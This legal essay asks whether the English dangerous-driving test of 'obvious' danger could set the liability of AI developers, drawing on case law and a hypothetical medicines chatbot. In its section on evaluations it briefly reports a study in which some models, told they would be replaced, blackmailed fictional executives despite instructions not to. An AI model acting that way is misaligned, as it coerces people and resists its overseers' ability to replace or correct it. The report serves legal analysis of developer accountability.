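# Could the English dangerous-driving test of "obvious" danger govern the liability of AI developers?

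## The question and the legal terms it uses

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release, and a company's tests can reveal a hazard that nobody else knows about. If the system later injures someone, a court needs a standard for judging the company's conduct. Courts often use the "reasonable person", an imagined person who takes ordinary care. But a reasonable person with only public information would not have known about the hazard, so a test limited to that person's knowledge could clear the company even though it knew.

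The English test for dangerous driving, in section 2A of the Road Traffic Act 1988, compares the accused with a "competent and careful driver" to whom the danger would have been obvious. The court assumes that this imagined driver also knows any circumstances that the accused is shown to have known. It therefore compares a driver who knows of a hidden brake fault with a careful driver who knows of it too.

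A test of this kind is a hybrid standard. It depends on what a competent person would have realised, given the facts such a person would be expected to know and those the defendant actually knew. The proposal is to judge AI developers in the same way, replacing the driver with a competent and careful developer and counting the company's own test results among the known facts. Dangerous driving is a crime, whereas someone injured by an AI system would normally sue for money. The test could therefore become a rule in civil claims or part of a new criminal offence, and several of the terms below matter because these two forms differ.

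### Objective and subjective tests

A test is objective when it measures the defendant against an outside standard, and subjective when the answer depends on what was in the defendant's own mind. Careless driving is an objective offence. The CPS's *Road Traffic*, the guidance that the Crown Prosecution Service gives its prosecutors, defines it as driving below the level that one would expect of a competent and careful driver, so a driver whose honest best falls below that level still commits it. Perjury is subjective. The prosecution must prove that the defendant knew a statement to be false or believed it untrue, as the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) explains. (The Commission is the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, and this is a discussion paper without proposals for reform.)

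Subjective tests vary in strictness, and knowledge is the hardest for a prosecutor to prove. Recklessness requires that the defendant was aware of a risk and unreasonably took it. Wilful blindness means suspecting a fact and deliberately not checking, which the law often treats as knowing it. Negligence requires none of these states of mind. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on how to measure what a company knows, gives the example of a firm that trains a medical diagnosis system mostly on patients from one demographic group and never builds the audits that would reveal how it performs on others. The firm is negligent because it failed to find out how well the system works, not because it chose to release one it knew was poor.

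The hybrid standard is partly objective and partly subjective. The court judges the danger objectively, so a defendant's sincere opinion that the risk was acceptable is no defence. The subjective part is that the court includes what this particular defendant knew among the facts it considers.

### Civil claims, criminal charges and proof

In a criminal case the state normally prosecutes, and a conviction brings punishment. In a civil case the injured person, the claimant, usually seeks damages. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that the choice between criminal and civil cases matters for AI companies because damages only transfer money, while a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and can support an order to withdraw a model.

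The standard of proof is the degree of certainty that a court requires. A civil claimant must prove the case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. A prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. The same evidence about an accident can therefore meet the civil standard but not the criminal one.

The burden of proof is a separate rule that determines which side must prove the case. It normally lies on the claimant or the prosecution, but Parliament can shift part of it to the defendant. Slabe's model is the offence of failing to prevent fraud, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The prosecution must first prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation then escapes conviction only if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that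 it had reasonable prevention procedures.

### Negligence and strict liability

Where no contract settles who bears a loss, the usual civil route in England is the law of negligence. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is a recent account of how negligence applies to AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of barristers, other lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it as a legal statement in July 2026. The statement binds no court, although one of the lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expects it to be highly influential. It is also largely a forecast, because negligence does not appear to have been applied to an AI failure so far, according to its drafters' view as reported by the Law Gazette.

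*AI liability*, a summary of the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, sets out four things a claimant in negligence must establish. The first is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take care for the claimant's safety or interests. Under the classic authority, *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a producer can owe this duty to a consumer with whom it never dealt. The second is breach, which means that the defendant did less than a reasonable person in the same position would have done. A defendant who meets that standard is not liable in negligence, however severe the injury.

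Causation is the third element. The usual question is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the breach. Even if it would not have, a defendant can sometimes argue that an unconnected later event broke the chain between the breach and the injury. AI makes the "but for" question harder to answer, because if nobody can tell why a system produced a particular output, it may be impossible to say what it would have produced had the developer acted differently.

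Finally, the harm must have been foreseeable, meaning of a kind that a reasonable person would have anticipated as a real possibility. The claimant need not show that anyone could have predicted the exact mechanism. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that has never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons that no one can discover. The injury is still foreseeable, because a machine moving about the same rooms as a child might hurt the child somehow. The makers may still escape liability at the breach stage if they took every reasonable precaution. The dangerous-driving test sets a much higher threshold than foreseeability because the danger must be obvious, and a developer could easily foresee a harm that was never obvious in that sense.

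Under strict liability, a claimant must prove the injury and its cause but not the defendant's fault, so even a careful defendant can be liable. In England the main example relevant here is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers strictly liable for defective products. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Act covers AI inside a physical product such as a robot, but that software alone is unlikely to count as "goods".

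### Developers, deployers and evaluations

A developer builds and releases an AI system, and a deployer puts it to use in a product or an organisation. Many companies can be involved. In the typical sequence the Law Commission describes, someone collects data, someone trains a model on it, and others design a product around the model and "fine-tune" it (train it further for a particular task). The product is then tested, released and monitored in use. Four or five firms might work on a hospital's diagnostic tool. Lawyers therefore often distinguish the developer of a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model that others build on, from the developer of an application with a narrower purpose.

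One company can fill several of these roles. The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the United States Senate, defines a deployer as a person, "including a developer", who uses or operates an AI system for their own purposes or for use by a third party. A firm that builds a chatbot and runs it for the public would be both a developer and a deployer.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model or a finished system. Testers give it a set of questions, conversations or simulated situations and score what it does against a criterion such as "gives the correct dose" or "refuses to help with the attack". The result is often a failure rate. Some evaluations test for ordinary errors and others for behaviour that nobody intended. The Law Commission describes an evaluation in which a leading developer placed 16 advanced models in a simulated company, gave them access to email, and told them that they would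 be replaced or that the company's goals had changed. Some models blackmailed fictional executives, even when expressly instructed not to.

That developer published its findings. A private evaluation result is one that outsiders have not seen, and little in Britain compels a company to disclose it. The government's AI Security Institute tests new models, but by agreement with the companies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor the disclosure of incidents. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that the RISE Act, a 2025 US bill, would give developers immunity from civil suits if they published their evaluation methods, performance figures and known failure modes, and updated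 them within 30 days of discovering a new flaw.

Secrecy creates a problem of evidence as well as of standards. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that has drafted a model law on strict liability, calls proof of negligence an "impossible burden" for victims when the relevant choices are hidden inside a few companies. That overstates the difficulty, at least in American courts. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault through AI systems, notes that American courts in product liability cases have long admitted a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of what it knew. A result that was private at release may therefore reach a jury a few years later. But the victim must first get the case that far, often without knowing that the report exists.

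### The chatbot example

The following facts are invented, and they stay the same throughout.

A firm develops a chatbot that gives members of the public information about medicines. Before release, its staff run 2,000 long test conversations in which the chatbot should warn the user that two drugs are dangerous together. It omits the warning in 40 of them. The firm does not publish the result, and no one outside the firm knows of it.

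After the firm releases the chatbot, users hold about 50,000 conversations of the same kind each month. In one of them, the warning does not appear, and the user takes the two drugs together and is injured.

### Where the law stands

Applying the dangerous-driving test to AI developers is a proposal that no legislature had adopted by early December 2026. Existing statutes mostly address other matters.

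Britain has no general AI statute that could have adopted the "obvious" danger test. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for such a statute in September. Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the country had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and counted inadequate liability among ten gaps. It recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The government has acted first on inspection. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reported that in October the government tabled a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems. This power could reveal private results, but it would not settle when a company is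 liable for them. The European Union's AI Act sets regulatory duties according to the kind of AI system.

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws on frontier AI. These laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank study. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that California's law creates no new liability for harm that AI causes. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had traded away the liability provisions. Congress has been slower still, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) expected people seeking compensation or other remedies in the near term to rely on existing law.

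Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that around the start of October several senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Later that month a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act is probably the bill closest to the driving test. As Forkast describes it, the Act would expose a company to both prosecution and civil suits if it failed to repair a known loophole in its system. The company's knowledge of a fault would therefore create a duty to repair it, whereas a driver's knowledge changes what the imagined competent person is aware of, and the court must still decide whether the danger would have been obvious to that person.

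## When a danger counts as "obvious"

Section 2A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* defines two ways of driving dangerously. The first concerns the manner of driving. The prosecution must prove both that the driving fell "far below" the standard of a competent and careful driver and that such a driver would have found the danger of driving like that obvious. The second concerns the vehicle. However well someone handles it, they drive dangerously if a competent and careful driver would have found it obvious that the vehicle, in its "current state", was dangerous to drive. In both cases, the danger must be of injury to a person or of serious damage to property.

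### Bad driving and unsafe vehicles

Driving must fall "far below" the expected standard to be dangerous, but any shortfall is enough for it to be careless. The CPS tells prosecutors that racing may be dangerous, as may overtaking where nobody could do so safely. Looking away briefly to tune a radio, or running a red light by mistake, may be only careless. Deliberately bad driving is the clearest case of dangerous driving, but a serious enough mistake can also qualify, and the CPS gives the example of a driver who pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. Prosecutors assess the error and not its results, so a death does not turn careless driving into dangerous driving.

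Driving that meets one limb of the test usually meets the other, but Ormerod and Laird (2021) point out exceptions in *Selected road traffic offences*, a chapter of their criminal law textbook. Careless driving may well create a risk of injury without falling far below the standard, and driving can fall far below the standard without creating a risk to anyone.

In *Kai Nathanial Holder v R* (2023), a 17-year-old rode a stolen scooter at between 37 and 44 mph along a residential road with a 20 mph limit. He lost control while looking back over his shoulder, and his 14-year-old passenger, who had no helmet, was killed. He admitted that his driving was careless but denied that it was dangerous. The Court of Appeal held that the jury could consider the missing helmet under both limbs, because a careful rider with an unprotected passenger would not have ridden like that and because the missing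 helmet made the danger of injury more obvious. It added that the missing helmet alone could not have supported a conviction.

The route for unsafe vehicles does not require driving "far below" the expected standard, so the case depends entirely on whether the danger was obvious. This route covers loads and trailers as well as mechanical faults, although the courts have read "current state" to exclude a vehicle's original design. Ormerod and Laird note that jurors need not agree on which of the two routes makes the driving dangerous. The vehicle route is the closer analogy for AI developers, because an injured user will usually complain that the company released a system in an unsafe condition.

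The imagined driver is normally an ordinary motorist, but Parliament has made one exception, for police drivers with prescribed training. When they drive for police purposes, courts now compare them with a competent and careful constable who has had the same training. A statute that named a "competent and careful developer" would therefore not be the first to use a specialist as the standard.

Dangerous driving carries serious criminal penalties. Ormerod and Laird give maximum prison terms of two years for dangerous driving and five years for causing serious injury by it. They give 14 years for causing death, but the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 raised that maximum to life imprisonment for offences committed on or after 28 June 2022.

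### Why the test leaves out the driver's state of mind

English law had an objective offence of dangerous driving before the present one. In the leading case, *R v Evans* (1962), the court held that a driver could be guilty even while "doing his incompetent best", as quoted in *know the law*, a column in the trade magazine Commercial Motor. Parliament abolished that offence in 1977 and kept only reckless driving as the serious charge. Commercial Motor said the following year that recklessness would be much harder to prove, because it implied that the driver knew the possible consequences and did not care.

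A government review set up in 1985 under Dr Peter North published its report, known as the North Report, in 1988. According to Commercial Motor's *Legal changes advocated by North Report*, the review found recklessness so difficult to prove that prosecutors often charged bad drivers only with careless or drink driving. The old offence required evidence of what the driver had been thinking, which was hard to obtain. North therefore recommended an offence based directly on the quality of the driving.

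Another aim of the review was to close a gap in the law of recklessness. As the courts then defined it, a person was reckless if they saw a risk and took it anyway, or gave no thought to an obvious risk. A driver who considered the risk and foolishly decided there was none might fit neither description. An objective test closes this gap. That would matter for AI too, because a developer could study a worrying test result and sincerely conclude that the system was safe.

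In a written answer in Parliament's official record, Hansard's *HL Deb 26 July 1988* (1988), the transport minister Lord Brabazon accepted that the reckless driving offences did not work satisfactorily in England and Wales. A White Paper had proposed abolishing them by the time of the debate in Hansard's *HL Deb 05 April 1989* (1989). The present test replaced them on 1 July 1992, according to the amendment notes to the *Road Traffic Act 1988*.

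Ormerod and Laird doubt that such a serious offence should ignore the driver's state of mind. A judge would sentence a thoughtless driver more leniently than one who deliberately put others at risk, so they ask why that difference should not also affect guilt. They also doubt that a driver's thoughts are harder to prove than those of someone using a hedge trimmer or a chainsaw.

North answered the chainsaw comparison, although he was defending the lesser offence of careless driving. He conceded that there was no great logical difference between careless use of a chainsaw and careless use of a car, but said that careless driving, unlike careless use of chainsaws, contributed to more than 5,000 deaths a year. Because cars were so dangerous and so common, he argued, society had chosen to regulate them strictly, much as it punishes a factory owner who leaves a machine unguarded. Ormerod and Laird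 reply that nobody has shown that the offence of careless driving keeps deaths down.

North's answer explains why the law might punish carelessness on the roads, but not why an offence that can now carry life imprisonment should treat careless and callous drivers alike when deciding guilt. The court in *Evans* partly met this objection by holding that a driver's state of mind is highly relevant to the sentence. The high threshold also helps, because a driver who falls far below the standard in the face of an obvious danger is seldom blameless. If Parliament kept the objective test for AI developers but lowered the threshold, it would lose that safeguard. The objection has much less force in a civil claim, because negligence is already judged without regard to the defendant's state of mind and leads to damages, not prison.

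### How obvious is obvious?

The leading case on the meaning of "obvious" is *R v Strong* (1995). The defendant had bought a car only a few days before a fatal accident. It was badly corroded, but he could have discovered this only by going underneath. The Court of Appeal held that a danger is obvious only if a competent and careful driver would have "seen or realised" it "at first glance", and the corrosion did not meet that test. The Law Gazette reported the decision as one about looking under a newly acquired vehicle, so the result could be different for someone who has owned and serviced the car for years.

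The same court applied this reading to a commercial vehicle in *Regina v Roberts and George* (1996). A wheel had come loose from a lorry, and the prosecution alleged poor maintenance but did not criticise the driving. The trial judge had used the word "negligence" in directing the jury. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because the defect had to be evident at first glance, and negligence was not enough. This significantly limits how the test could apply to AI, because a company that carelessly failed to run a safety test might be negligent, but its failure would not by itself make the hidden danger obvious.

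In a later case, the court discouraged judges from defining "obvious" for juries at all, because it is an ordinary English word. Ormerod and Laird call that case *Marsh*, but the Court of Appeal called it *Morris* in *Marchant & Anor, R v* (2003). An online case index also lists it as *Regina v Morris*, but the index cites *Marchant* and may have copied the name from it. All three sources give the same reference, the Court of Appeal's criminal judgment number 137 of 2002.

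Courts continued to use *Strong* after the ruling. *Marchant* repeated the "first glance" wording a year later, and *Holder* did so in 2023. The two approaches are compatible if jurors apply the ordinary word "obvious" and judges use the phrase from *Strong* to decide whether the evidence could support a conviction.

Jurors have considerable freedom in applying the test. In *DPP v Milton*, the judges quoted Lord Woolf's view that the jury should set the standard of what is dangerous. This suits driving because jurors have long experience of roads, but Ormerod and Laird cite research suggesting that the public has no consistent idea of what a competent and careful driver would do. Jurors would have even less basis for judging what a competent AI developer would notice, and would probably need expert witnesses to tell them.

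Two appeals show how high the threshold is. In *R v Few* (2005), as Ormerod and Laird describe it, the defendant had tied straw bales to a trailer by a method used for more than 25 years without mishap. The Court of Appeal held that no jury could reasonably have found the method inherently dangerous. In *R v Kondeh Conteh* (2003), as summarised by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, a motorist drove at 20 mph in a permanent bus lane, then turned left just beyond a pelican crossing, where pedestrians cross at traffic lights. The court held that this did not fall far below the required standard, and that it would not have been obvious to a competent and careful driver that driving this way was dangerous.

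### Dangers that are foreseeable but not obvious

*Conteh* also shows how "obvious" differs from "foreseeable". Any driver who passes a pedestrian crossing can foresee a real possibility that someone will step into the road, and should be ready for it. But a danger is obvious only when it is "plain for all to see", in Ormerod and Laird's words, and a car moving at 20 mph near a crossing does not usually present such a danger.

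A foreseeable danger can also fail the test because it is out of sight. Anyone who buys a used car can foresee that it might be rusty underneath, and a cautious buyer would have it inspected. In *Strong* the rust was severe enough to be fatal, but the danger was not obvious because nobody could see it without getting under the car. In *Conteh* the crossing was in plain view, and the difficulty was instead that it presented only a slight danger.

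English law has a separate offence that covers hidden defects. Section 40A of the Road Traffic Act makes it a crime to use a vehicle whose condition involves a danger of injury, whether or not anyone could have noticed the danger. The trial judge in *Marchant* said that section 40A covers latent defects, while the dangerous-driving test requires patent ones, and the Court of Appeal saw no error in this. Section 40A is the less serious offence, so Parliament has reserved the heavier penalties for dangers that a competent driver would have recognised.

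The danger from the medicines chatbot is clearly foreseeable, because chatbots make mistakes and a reasonable person would anticipate that one might fail to warn a user about two drugs. That would normally satisfy the foreseeability requirement in a negligence claim, but it would not satisfy the dangerous-driving test, because knowing that chatbots can be wrong does not make it obvious that releasing this one would be dangerous.

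### Can a danger be obvious from statistics alone?

The firm that built the chatbot has more than a general awareness. Its staff found 40 missing warnings in 2,000 test conversations, a failure rate of 2%. If the rate is the same in real use, then 2% of 50,000 conversations is about 1,000 missing warnings every month. (A sample of this size leaves some uncertainty about the true rate, and real users may behave differently from testers.)

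Most of those 1,000 users will probably come to no harm. Some will already know about the interaction, and others will not take the drugs together. If one missing warning in 500 led to an injury, the chatbot would injure about two people a month, but the risk in any single conversation would be only 1 in 25,000. Someone watching one of these conversations would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

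One answer is that such a danger cannot be obvious. The court in *Strong* required a danger that a person would see or realise at first glance, and no one can see a 2% failure rate by glancing at a conversation. Someone would have to run thousands of tests and count the failures, which is closer to inspecting a car from underneath than to looking at it.

A small risk also should not count as an obvious danger just because it is repeated many times. A company that runs thousands of delivery vans can predict with near certainty that one of its drivers will eventually injure someone, however careful they all are, but that does not make each van obviously dangerous. If it did, every successful product would eventually fail the test, and a company would become more culpable simply by having more customers.

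The opposite answer relies on the word "realised". A danger need not be visible if a competent person would grasp it immediately from the facts in front of them. If a car's brakes fail at random on one press in 50, each press will probably work, and a passenger might notice nothing on a short trip. But over 35 presses, the chance of at least one failure is slightly over 50% (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51). A competent driver who knew the failure rate would realise without doing that calculation that the car was unsafe to drive, so the danger is obvious even though it is only a probability.

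On this view, the first answer is based on the wrong event. A driver decides to make a journey, not to press the brake once, and the court asks whether the driving is dangerous. A developer likewise decides to release a system, and that one decision exposes the users in all 50,000 conversations. The Act also refers to injury to "any person", so the prosecution need not identify in advance who is at risk. *Few* also gives this view some support, because if 25 years without mishap can show that a method is not obviously dangerous, 40 failures in 2,000 attempts should be able to count as evidence that a method is.

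Prosecutors have already relied on a statistical danger. In *R v Muhammed*, which arose from a 2018 crash on the M62 motorway, they argued that a 16-year-old tyre was more likely to burst because of its age and the car's speed. The jury convicted, but the appeal was about causation and seat belts, so the case is weak authority on whether such a danger can be obvious.

The second answer is better, because the brake example is persuasive and the wording of section 2A does not require a danger that a person can see. But the delivery vans show that this answer needs a limit. For ordinary driving, the "far below" limb provides one. Careful van drivers meet the expected standard, so a court never has to decide whether their accidents, taken together, were obvious. The vehicle route, which most resembles the release of an AI system, has no such limb. A rule for developers based on that route would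 need its own way to exclude the small risks that remain in any competently made product. The test could be, for instance, whether the failure rate was far worse than competent developers normally accept for a harm of that severity.

Whether the chatbot firm would win by that measure depends on how often similar systems omit such warnings and how badly the omissions hurt people. But the question arises only for someone who has the figures. Without the firm's test results, a competent developer would see a chatbot that nearly always gives the right warning, and its fault would be as well hidden as the corrosion in *Strong*.

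## How the driver's own knowledge enters the test

Section 2A(3) of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* determines which facts the imagined competent and careful driver is taken to know. These include the circumstances of which that driver "could be expected to be aware" and "any circumstances shown to have been within the knowledge of the accused". Under the second part, the knowledge clause, a driver who knew about a danger can be guilty even if it was hidden from everyone else.

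### How a jury applies the clause

A jury can apply the clause in three steps. It starts with the facts a competent driver in the accused's place could be expected to notice, such as rain, a sharp bend or a bald tyre. It then adds any other facts the prosecution has proved the accused knew. Finally, it asks what would be obvious to a competent and careful driver who knew all those facts.

Ormerod and Laird give the example of a car that swerves to the right under hard braking. A driver who reasonably does not know about the fault is not driving dangerously, or even carelessly, by using the car. Once the driver finds out, using the car may be dangerous driving, but not if the swerve is so slight that a competent driver who knew of it would see no obvious danger. Likewise, someone who knows that the road surface is uneven round the next bend may have to slow down where a stranger would not.

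A driver's knowledge affects both limbs of the test for dangerous driving, because it can make a danger obvious and change what one would expect a competent driver to do. A competent driver who knew that the car swerved would brake earlier and leave more room, or would not drive it. Since September 2007, the statutory definition of careless driving has also required courts to consider what the driver knew, so a driver who fails to allow for a known fault may be guilty of careless driving even if the danger was not obvious.

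Under the clause, the court considers what the driver knew in addition to what a competent driver would have noticed. The accused's failure to notice a defect or a loose load therefore helps him only if a competent driver would have missed it too.

The prosecution must prove what the accused knew, which can be difficult if he denies it. In *R v Muhammed*, the case of the 16-year-old tyre that burst on the M62, the driver said at trial that he had been unaware of any damage. The car had passed its annual roadworthiness test four months earlier. But he had refused to tell the police when he last looked at the tyres, and the Court of Appeal held that this refusal could count against him in deciding what he knew. The court also relied on visible cracks in the tyre wall, although the damage that triggered the blowout was older and hidden in the structure of the tread. The jury could find that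 a competent driver would have noticed the cracks, or that this driver had seen them.

### Facts and opinions

The clause covers "circumstances", meaning facts about the situation, not the accused's judgement of how dangerous they were. A driver who says "I knew about the brakes, but I thought the car was safe" has admitted the fact the prosecution needed to prove. His opinion is no defence, because the jury asks what a competent driver with the same information would have realised.

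The courts have applied this strictly. In *Regina v Collins* (1997), a police driver crossed a junction at high speed and hit another vehicle, causing two deaths. He said he had believed that other officers were controlling the traffic there and that it was safe to cross. The Court of Appeal held that his belief about safety was irrelevant. This may seem harsh, since he thought it was safe because of a factual belief that officers were at the junction. One explanation is that the clause covers only what the accused knew, and nobody can know something that is untrue.

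The same distinction would apply to the firm with the medicines chatbot. If its test result counts as a circumstance, the facts given to the imagined developer would include the 40 missing warnings in 2,000 conversations, but not the staff's sincere view that a 2% failure rate was acceptable.

Judges call the test "wholly objective". Lord Woolf, then Lord Chief Justice, used the phrase in 2001 in a case about a driver who had pressed the wrong pedal, and the High Court repeated it in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Milton* (2006). The phrase accurately describes how the jury assesses danger, because the jury always applies the standards of the competent and careful driver, not the accused's own.

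But the verdict can depend on what the accused knew. Suppose two people take turns driving the same car, which is badly corroded underneath, along the same road at the same speed. If only one of them has read a mechanic's report about the corrosion, only that person is driving dangerously. "Hybrid" is a fair description of the test because the jury considers what the accused knew but judges the driving by an objective standard.

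When a competent driver would have missed the fault, the prosecution must prove that the accused knew about it. A person convicted on that basis therefore had the information needed to avoid the danger. This partly answers Ormerod and Laird's objection that such a serious offence should not ignore the driver's state of mind.

### The driver's own condition

The clause most obviously covers facts about the vehicle and the road. In *R v Woodward* (1994), the Court of Appeal extended it to facts about the driver. Lord Taylor, the Lord Chief Justice, held that the jury could hear evidence of the accused's drinking, because drinking a large quantity of alcohol was a circumstance within the accused's knowledge. He added that it would be strange if Parliament had made it an offence to drive a dangerously defective vehicle but not to drive while in a dangerously defective state through drink.

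The decision surprised Ormerod and Laird. The North Report had recommended that the new offence should cover unfit drivers as well as unfit vehicles, but Parliament mentioned only vehicles. They also find it odd to call a driver's drunkenness a "circumstance" within his knowledge.

In *R v Marison* (1996), the court applied similar reasoning to illness. A diabetic driver knew he was at real risk of a sudden hypoglycaemic attack, in which low blood sugar can leave a person confused or unconscious. He had an attack at the wheel, drove onto the wrong side of the road and killed someone. The court upheld his conviction for causing death by dangerous driving. Ormerod and Laird report that it saw no relevant difference between incapacity caused by alcohol and by diabetes. In both cases, the jury must ask whether the danger of driving in that condition would be obvious to a competent driver.

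*Marison* is useful for AI because the driver knew only that he might have an attack on that journey, not that he would. If a known risk can be a circumstance, a developer's knowledge that its system sometimes fails could be one too. However, a later court read *Marison* more narrowly, so it is not strong authority for this point.

That later case was the Court of Appeal's *Webster v R* (2006). Webster was giving Westbrook a lift home and let him take the wheel, though Westbrook had been drinking all day. Westbrook reached about 75 mph on a country road, and the car went through a hedge into a field. A passenger was thrown out and died. Westbrook pleaded guilty to causing death by dangerous driving, and the prosecution charged Webster with aiding and abetting him. It argued that driving while drunk is always dangerous driving, so it was enough that Webster knew Westbrook was drunk when he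 let him drive.

The court agreed that this was good sense but held that it was not the law, for three reasons. Section 2A defines dangerous driving by the manner of driving or the state of the vehicle, and does not make the state of the driver a separate basis for the offence. *Woodward* had decided only that a jury could hear evidence of drinking, not that such evidence was enough to convict. The government had considered North's proposal on unfit drivers in its 1989 White Paper and declined to adopt it. The court explained *Marison* as a case about automatism, a defence for people who have lost conscious control of their actions. The diabetic driver had plainly driven dangerously by crossing to the wrong side of the road, and the issue was whether he could rely on that defence.

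Under *Webster*, therefore, the knowledge clause supplies facts for the two existing routes to conviction but does not create a third. A drunk driver who drives faultlessly commits other offences, but not dangerous driving. A driver who knows that the vehicle has an obviously dangerous defect, however, is guilty however well he drives it, because Parliament provided a route for unsafe vehicles. A statute for AI developers would need a similar route for unsafe systems. Otherwise a developer's knowledge of a fault would count only as evidence about how it did its work.

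The court quashed Webster's conviction because the prosecution had to prove that he actually foresaw that Westbrook was likely to drive dangerously, not just that he ought to have foreseen it. A person who helps a dangerous driver can therefore escape conviction because they failed to realise what a competent person would have realised, but the driver cannot.

### Can knowledge help the defence?

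In all of these cases the prosecution used the accused's knowledge against him, but Mark Milton, a police officer, tried to use his own knowledge in his favour. One night in December 2003 he drove an unmarked police car at an average of about 148 mph along a stretch of motorway, and at up to 91 mph in a 30 mph zone. He was a highly trained driver practising in an unfamiliar car, as his force had told him to do, and was not answering an emergency.

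A district judge acquitted Milton, and the prosecution appealed to the High Court. Milton's lawyer argued that if *Woodward* allowed prosecutors to rely on a driver's drunkenness, the defence should be able to rely on a driver's exceptional skill, since the driver knew about both. Lady Justice Hallett at first found this argument attractive, but she also saw force in the reply that Parliament could not have wanted evidence about the accused's driving ability in every case. She provisionally disagreed with Milton's argument but left the point open.

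She allowed the prosecution's appeal because the district judge had overlooked important facts, including the position of other road users. Milton was only practising, so he could not use his siren or lights to warn them. Anyone pulling out of a side road or overtaking a lorry would have been taken completely by surprise. She also held that the district judge should have ignored the opinions of the police drivers who testified that Milton's driving was not dangerous.

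A second district judge convicted Milton, believing that the Act prevented him from considering the officer's skill. Milton appealed, and in 2007 the High Court disagreed. Black explains in *Road traffic update* that the court read the clause as covering facts that help the driver as well as those that harm him. The court's examples were a sudden brake failure, the need to respond to an emergency, and special skill. To prevent every motorist from arguing about ability, it said that only extreme skill or an almost complete lack of experience could affect the decision. It then sent the case back for a third trial.

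The Court of Appeal rejected this view of skill two years later, in *Regina v Bannister*. Another police officer with advanced training had driven at over 110 mph on a wet motorway, lost control and crashed. The court reasoned that taking his skill into account would mean comparing him with a specially skilled driver, whereas the Act required a comparison with a competent and careful one. *R v Craig Bannister (2009)*, a 2009 case note by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA), records that the court overruled the 2007 decision and treated a lack of skill as equally irrelevant. Bannister still won his appeal, because the trial judge's directions might have confused the jury about whether it mattered that he was on police business.

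*Bannister* concerned skill, and its reasoning does not prevent a driver from relying on other favourable facts. The Act refers to "any circumstances", not only incriminating ones. Suppose a driver overtakes just before a blind bend because a marshal has told him that the road ahead is closed to oncoming traffic. If the road really is closed, a competent driver who knew this might see no obvious danger, so the driver's knowledge can help him without changing the standard. A developer could use the same argument if its private tests showed that an apparent fault was harmless.

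### Why skill is different from a known fact

*Bannister* distinguishes a driver's knowledge of facts from his skill. If the accused knows that the brakes are weak, the jury can imagine an ordinary competent driver who also knows this. It cannot give that driver years of advanced training, because he would no longer be an ordinary competent driver.

Ormerod and Laird call the distinction between a driver's ability and the circumstances "a fine one". Drunkenness is the difficult case, because it reduces a driver's ability but the courts treat it as a circumstance. In *Marison* the court asked whether it would be obvious to a competent driver that driving in the accused's condition would be dangerous. A jury could ask the same question about a highly trained officer. Ormerod and Laird argue that the jury could take the driver's expertise into account and the test would still be objective, provided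 that the jury judged the danger by an outside standard.

The reasoning in *Bannister* therefore does not fully explain why impaired ability counts and exceptional ability does not. Hallett's judgment offers a more practical defence of that result. A drunk driver adds a hazard to the road, but skill does not remove the risk that other people will not expect a car at 148 mph. Excluding skill also keeps the trial focused on the driving rather than on a long dispute about the driver's talents.

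If courts applied this distinction between skill and knowledge to AI, a developer could not argue that its engineers were so talented that they could safely release a system that others could not. A court also would not hold the firm to a higher standard merely because its engineers were unusually able. But if those engineers discovered a fault that ordinary engineers would have missed, the court would treat the fault as known to the firm and take it into account.

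### The separate standard for police drivers

After *Bannister*, the courts judged trained police drivers as if they were ordinary motorists. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, campaigned for eight years to change the law. Its leaflet *Advice to police drivers*, produced with the National Police Chiefs' Council, complains that officers had to rely on the discretion of investigators and prosecutors to avoid charges.

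Parliament introduced the comparison with a competent and careful constable in the *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022*. The change took effect on 26 October 2022, according to the Home Office's *Circular 009/2022* (2022), and the first regulations on training followed a month later. The Police Federation warns that officers whose training is out of date lose the new test's protection, even if a senior officer has assured them they are covered.

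Parliament accepted the logic of *Bannister* and changed the imagined person to a constable, rather than treating skill as a circumstance, as the 2007 approach did. The knowledge clause works in the same way for this constable, who also knows any additional facts that the accused officer knew. The standard is still objective because it depends on a course the officer has completed, not on the officer's talent. The regulations specify each course by its title, length, trainer-to-student ratio and the time before an officer needs a refresher.

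The Act covers police officers, certain police staff and trainers, and the National Crime Agency, but not ambulance or fire crews. The old rule in *Bannister* therefore still applies to a paramedic who drives at high speed, however well trained.

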